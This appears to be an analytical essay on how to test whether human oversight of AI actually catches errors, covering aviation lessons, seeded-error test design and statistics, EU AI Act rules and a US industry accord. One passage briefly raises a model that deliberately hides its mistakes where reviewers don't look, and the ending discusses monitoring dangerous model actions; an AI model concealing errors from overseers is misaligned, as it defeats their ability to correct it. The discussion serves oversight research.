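An airliner design stays in service for decades, and its maker needs approval for significant changes, but AI companies release new models every few months. Gaube and colleagues list short development cycles among the reasons AI is hard to oversee, along with model drift, in which a system's performance changes over time.

Suppose a reviewer sees 50 outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong. The reviewer sees one error a day on average, so collecting 200 errors takes about 200 working days, and the company may have replaced the model twice by then.

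Old test results can still be useful after an AI system is updated. To check, an organisation can run both versions on the same few thousand cases and compare their mistakes. If the mistakes are mostly the same, the old catch rate is still a reasonable guide. If the new version makes fewer but subtler mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, so the organisation has to measure the catch rate again.

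Pilots also know when to stop relying on an automatic system. Ong and colleagues give the example of automatic landing, which pilots may not use when the crosswind exceeds a stated maximum. They contrast this with language models, which can give a confident wrong answer with no sign that they have passed their limits. An overseer who doesn't know where the system fails has to be equally suspicious of everything, which is hard to keep up.

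### Shared errors and harm that nobody notices

If a thousand hospitals use the same model, they share its mistakes, much as a fleet of driverless cars does, so their experience is less informative than that of a thousand separate doctors. But once somebody notices a fault and tells the developer, the developer can correct every copy at once. Such a fix doesn't rely on one organization warning another. In aviation, United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA's pilots.

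People often won't notice an AI system's errors. A rejected job applicant rarely learns whether the software was wrong, and some errors are invisible in any single case. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified women. Most men are rejected too, so a reviewer who reads one application at a time may find each woman's rejection reasonable. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a seminar where a working group on hiring therefore separated the risk of a bad individual match from the risk of long-term discrimination. Gaube and colleagues propose that other staff look at totals over days or weeks, in addition to the person who reviews individual outputs.

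Sometimes the reviewer isn't competent to judge the system's output. Tests of the reviewer can then be unreliable too, because if the system is better than the experts who mark the answers, they may mark its correct answers wrong. In some cases the right answer becomes known later, as when a biopsy shows whether a suspicious growth was cancer. In others nobody ever finds out, for example, whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

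In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) thinks overseers of complex systems may need AI to help them. That seems right, but an AI assistant built on the same model as the system under review may share its blind spots.

### Reports and investigators

Aviation's last two advantages are institutions, so governments could copy them for AI. One AI accident has already had a full independent investigation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. An article in The Parliament Magazine notes that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The NTSB found that the operator had been distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent.

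The board could investigate because this was a road accident. No equivalent body investigates a wrongly refused benefit or a missed diagnosis. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system investigates a serious incident itself, in cooperation with the national authority that enforces the law. The provider knows the system best but also has an interest in finding the user at fault.

Together, the conditions favour deliberate tests over waiting for results. Ordinary use of AI produces many cases, but often too few recognised errors to judge oversight by its results before the next update.

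### Checklists or empirical tests?

In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues describe two ways an assessor could check whether human oversight satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act:

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor does | Confirms that there is training, a warning about automation bias and a stop button | Has overseers supervise the system for a set period and counts the errors they find and correct |
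| Main cost | Paperwork and an auditor's time | Specialists in psychology or user studies, and the overseers' time |
| Main weakness | Oversight that doesn't work can pass | The result may not hold for another workplace, team or version of the system |

A checklist takes little effort partly because it leaves out most of what matters. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add items forever, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift they should work. They also warn that an organisation can justify whatever arrangement it chose, in hindsight, as the best possible one.

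Empirical tests need repeating, but nobody has settled whether to repeat them after each software update, each change of staff or both. Researchers may also have to combine many experiments, because one good study may not be enough to show, for example, which kind of explanation helps overseers.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But bad oversight can also produce a clear result, as the double-checks in Westbrook's study would have done, so an unclear result should not be the only reason to run a test. It would be safer to base the decision on how much harm the system could do. A system that ranks cancer scans, for example, should have an empirical test even if its checklist result is good.

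The amount of work also depends on the kind of test. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to prepare a planted error, 10 minutes for an expert to confirm that it is wrong, and 3 minutes for a reviewer to deal with it. A test with 200 planted errors then takes about 93 hours, plus the time to design the test and analyse the results. A national benefits agency could easily spare that time, but a company with ten employees might not be able to. Following thousands of people to see whether oversight reduced harm would take far more work.

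Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance could keep small businesses from using AI. Providers could help by testing their systems with typical overseers and sharing the planted errors with customers. Customers would then need only a shorter test of their own. This would fit the way the Act divides duties between provider and deployer.

Neither method helps when people disagree about what counts as an error. Fairness, for example, has several reasonable definitions, and a system often can't satisfy all of them at once. A regulator has to choose one before anyone can measure how well an overseer enforces it.

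### A proposal to require randomised trials

The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a draft, recommended that the law recognise that human oversight can't always work. It also recommended that providers of high-risk systems be required to run randomised trials of human oversight as part of the assessment the draft already required. If a trial showed that overseers could not prevent a system's biases, the article recommended that nobody use the system in that form.

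The article cites an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This is a good reason to doubt that experience on the job will fix poor oversight.

The EU did not adopt the proposal. It also left out a European Parliament amendment, discussed by Laux, which said that people should not interfere with a system if doing so increases the risks or harms its performance. That amendment was closer to a rule about net effect than anything in the final Article 14.

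A compulsory trial would have two practical problems. The assessment takes place before the provider sells the system, so the overseers in the trial would not be the people who later oversee the system in use. The trial would also need a pass mark, and the article does not suggest one. A single catch rate for every use would make little sense, since a reviewer who improves the decisions of a poor system can make those of a good one worse. It might be better to require that decisions with oversight be measurably better than decisions without it, by a margin that depends on the use.

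It is also unclear what a provider should do if overrides make decisions worse in a trial. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let automation overrule the pilot to prevent human error, and that such a design would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for a person who can override the system. The provider could keep the override but slow it down, for example by sending each disputed case to a second reviewer. This might preserve the good overrides and prevent many of the bad ones, though the provider would have to test that too.

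Judging safety mechanisms by their results still seems right to me for systems that can seriously harm many people. Drug companies must run trials before they sell a drug, and a provider that relies on human oversight to make its system acceptable should similarly have some evidence that the oversight works.

### Training clinicians as airlines train pilots

If a test finds that overseers miss too much, the organisation has to change something. Ong and colleagues, a group of doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, propose borrowing several practices from aviation:

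- **Scenario training.** Clinicians would practise on simulated cases in which the AI fails, then discuss when they should have trusted, questioned or overridden it. European pilots must spend 48 hours in simulators every three years.
- **Benchmarking.** Hospitals would regularly measure how well clinicians work without AI. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already does this for the people who grade its images, but most doctors face no such test after they qualify.
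- **Minimum unaided practice.** Clinicians would handle some cases without AI, as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low.
- **Surprise breaks.** A hospital would sometimes switch the AI off unannounced to see whether staff could manage without it.

They also suggest keeping AI away from trainees until they have learned the basic skills, because someone who has always used it may never acquire them.

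Aviation's experience is partly a warning, because airlines had known about overreliance on automation for decades by 2013 and their training had not eliminated it. That year, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines jet approaching San Francisco believed that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed, but they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed.

Ong and colleagues don't report any trial showing that these practices make clinicians better at catching AI errors. They rely mainly on the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that clinicians lose skill. That study is only weak evidence of a decline, but it is still a reason for benchmarking.

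The proposals also measure two different abilities. A surprise break from the AI tests whether a doctor can do the job alone. An overseer needs to notice the AI's errors while using it, and only the scenario training practises this directly. A doctor who reads scans well alone may still defer to a confident wrong answer, so a hospital should record unaided accuracy separately from the share of AI errors that doctors catch. If unaided accuracy is high but doctors catch few of the AI's errors, more practice without AI probably won't help much, and it would make more sense for doctors to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

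Unaided practice could also harm patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it, so women whose scans were read without AI for practice might get worse care. Hospitals can avoid this by using old scans with known results, or by having the doctor read a new scan alone and then running the AI before anyone makes a decision.

### Designing a seeded-error test

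A seeded-error test places known errors in an overseer's normal work and counts how many the overseer catches. Airport security has used a version for decades. Software adds images of guns or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screeners whether they spotted the added images.

To test a reviewer of AI decisions, the organisation would first collect realistic errors. The best source is the current system's own mistakes, found through complaints, appeals and expert checks of random samples. Testers who invent errors tend to make them too obvious. The set should include both subtle and glaring errors, in roughly the proportions the system produces, and an independent expert should confirm each error. Planted cases must look like ordinary ones, with no odd file name or timestamp to reveal them.

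The planted errors then go into the normal workload at a low rate, because people find rare things harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half the cases contain errors will therefore make reviewers look better than they are. If the system normally errs 2% of the time, planting one error per hundred cases raises the rate to about 3%, which is probably close enough.

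Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not which cases contain them or when they will appear. Secret testing might give slightly more natural results, but it would damage trust once staff found out. Reviewers who know about the test may be more careful than usual, but running it for months reduces this effect, since few people can stay on their best behaviour that long. The software must also intercept every planted error after the reviewer has dealt with it, so that nobody loses a benefit or has an operation because of a test.

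The test also needs to compare results with and without oversight. If it is safe, the organisation can send a random share of real cases through without review, then compare outcomes for the people in each group. Otherwise, experts can compare the system's original outputs with the reviewer's final decisions, without being told which is which. This takes fewer resources but is less complete, because it misses indirect effects. For example, staff who receive the decisions may check them less carefully if they know that a reviewer already has.

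Laux distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who check decisions afterwards. Organisations should test both, because an auditor reading logs can miss planted errors just as a reviewer can. More generally, Laux argues that people designing institutions should assume overseers will sometimes fail.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors. The catch rate *c* is 75%, but another 200 errors would have given a slightly different figure. With *n* planted errors, the usual 95% interval is approximately

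*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

For 150 out of 200, the square root is about 0.031, so the interval is 75% plus or minus 6 points, or 69% to 81%. The width shrinks slowly as the test grows:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 62% to 88% |
| 200 | 150 | 69% to 81% |
| 800 | 600 | 72% to 78% |

Two hundred planted errors are enough to tell a good team from a poor one, but too few to rank the reviewers within a team. If ten reviewers each get 20 of the errors, someone who catches 15 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If new training raised the catch rate from 75% to 80%, an organisation would need about 1,100 planted errors with the old training and another 1,100 with the new to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

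The formula assumes that each error is an independent test of the reviewer, which may be false for AI because it repeats its mistakes. Suppose the 200 errors consist of 20 kinds with 10 examples each, and reviewers who miss one example tend to miss others of the same kind. If the correlation within each kind is 0.5, the 200 errors provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5), and the interval widens to between 61% and 89%. For the same number of planted errors, using more kinds with fewer examples of each therefore gives a more precise estimate.

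When a single miss could be disastrous, an organisation might want to show that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of errors. By the rule of three, the overseer would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row. If they missed one, the test would need about 470 errors. Even an overseer who misses only 0.5% of errors has just a 22% chance of catching 300 in a row. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 errors without a miss, which few organisations could arrange before the next update.

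Testers can't tell from the catch rate alone whether oversight helps. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 75% of its errors, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn less than about 1.5% of the right outputs. Suppose they wrongly overturn 20 out of 1,000 right outputs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, so review might be helping or hurting. If they wrongly overturn 196 out of 9,800, the range narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%, which is clearly above the break-even rate. Even with a sample this large, experts only have to recheck the outputs that reviewers overturned to count the wrong overturns.

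Planting errors steadily may be more practical than running one large test. Five a week gives 260 a year, and managers would notice a sharp fall in the catch rate within a few months. But if the model changes every three months, each version gets only about 65 planted errors, so the estimated catch rate for that version has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

### What planted errors leave out

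Testers can plant only errors that they know about, so a test will never include errors too hard for both the testers and the reviewer to recognize. A reviewer who catches 90% of last year's mistakes may catch none of a new kind. Test results are also a poor guide to how people would handle a model that deliberately hid its mistakes, since it might put them where reviewers don't look.

Bias that appears only in totals needs a different test. For example, the organisation could plant a skewed batch of decisions in the monthly figures and see whether anyone monitoring them reports the skew.

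Emergencies are difficult to plant in normal work. A false alarm might lead the operators of a power station to shut it down, so they have to practise in a simulator, where they expect trouble. Reviewers might also catch many trivial errors and miss the few that hurt people, so the organisation should report the results for serious errors separately, even though the smaller numbers make those results less certain.

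Tying reviewers' pay to the catch rate could also spoil the test, since they can raise the rate just by rejecting more outputs. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they found the test image, and giving reviewers similar feedback seems a better use of individual results than awarding bonuses.

### What European rules require

The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* records. They postponed Article 14 to December 2027 for most standalone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay partly to late technical standards.

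According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, on providers' quality management, and the standard on human oversight was still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October.

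This draft may matter more than the wording of Article 14, because a provider that follows the final official standard will be presumed to comply with the article. Providers will measure a catch rate if the standard requires one, but if it requires only training and a stop button, most will probably do no more than that.

One of the 2026 changes moved away from results. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, which an inspector could have checked by testing staff. The amended version requires them to take measures to support their staff's knowledge, which a company can do by offering a course. The European Union's stated reason is that the old duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies, and did not suit every organisation.

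The amendments also moved machinery out of the full high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write the same requirements, including those on monitoring and reporting incidents, into the separate law on machinery.

Two other articles come closer to requiring evidence. One of them, Article 72, obliges providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, so that they can check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight, so a regulator could read Article 72 as a duty to check that oversight still works.

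Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A 2025 California law also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

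Like pilots' reports to NASA, AI incident reports can reveal a new danger but not how often oversight fails. Authorities would learn more if the people filing them had to state whether a person had reviewed the output, how long the review took and whether the reviewer could have stopped the harm.

### What six American companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on its deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to announce a timetable for technical controls, and to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

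*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such events could be counted, although the accord sets no limit on how many are acceptable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

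| Rule or promise | What it asks for | Does it demand evidence of results? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can effectively oversee | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Data on performance throughout the system's life | Partly, and perhaps including oversight |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | Only of harm that somebody notices |
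| White House accord | An internal team, an auditor, controls and a board review | No |

Hiring an auditor by a certain date is a process measure, like fitting 99% of Teslas with a software update. But the auditor could still produce better evidence. With access to a company's logs, an auditor could check how many dangerous actions its human monitors had caught, and could plant some to see whether the monitors catch them. The companies would have to agree to this, because the accord doesn't require it.
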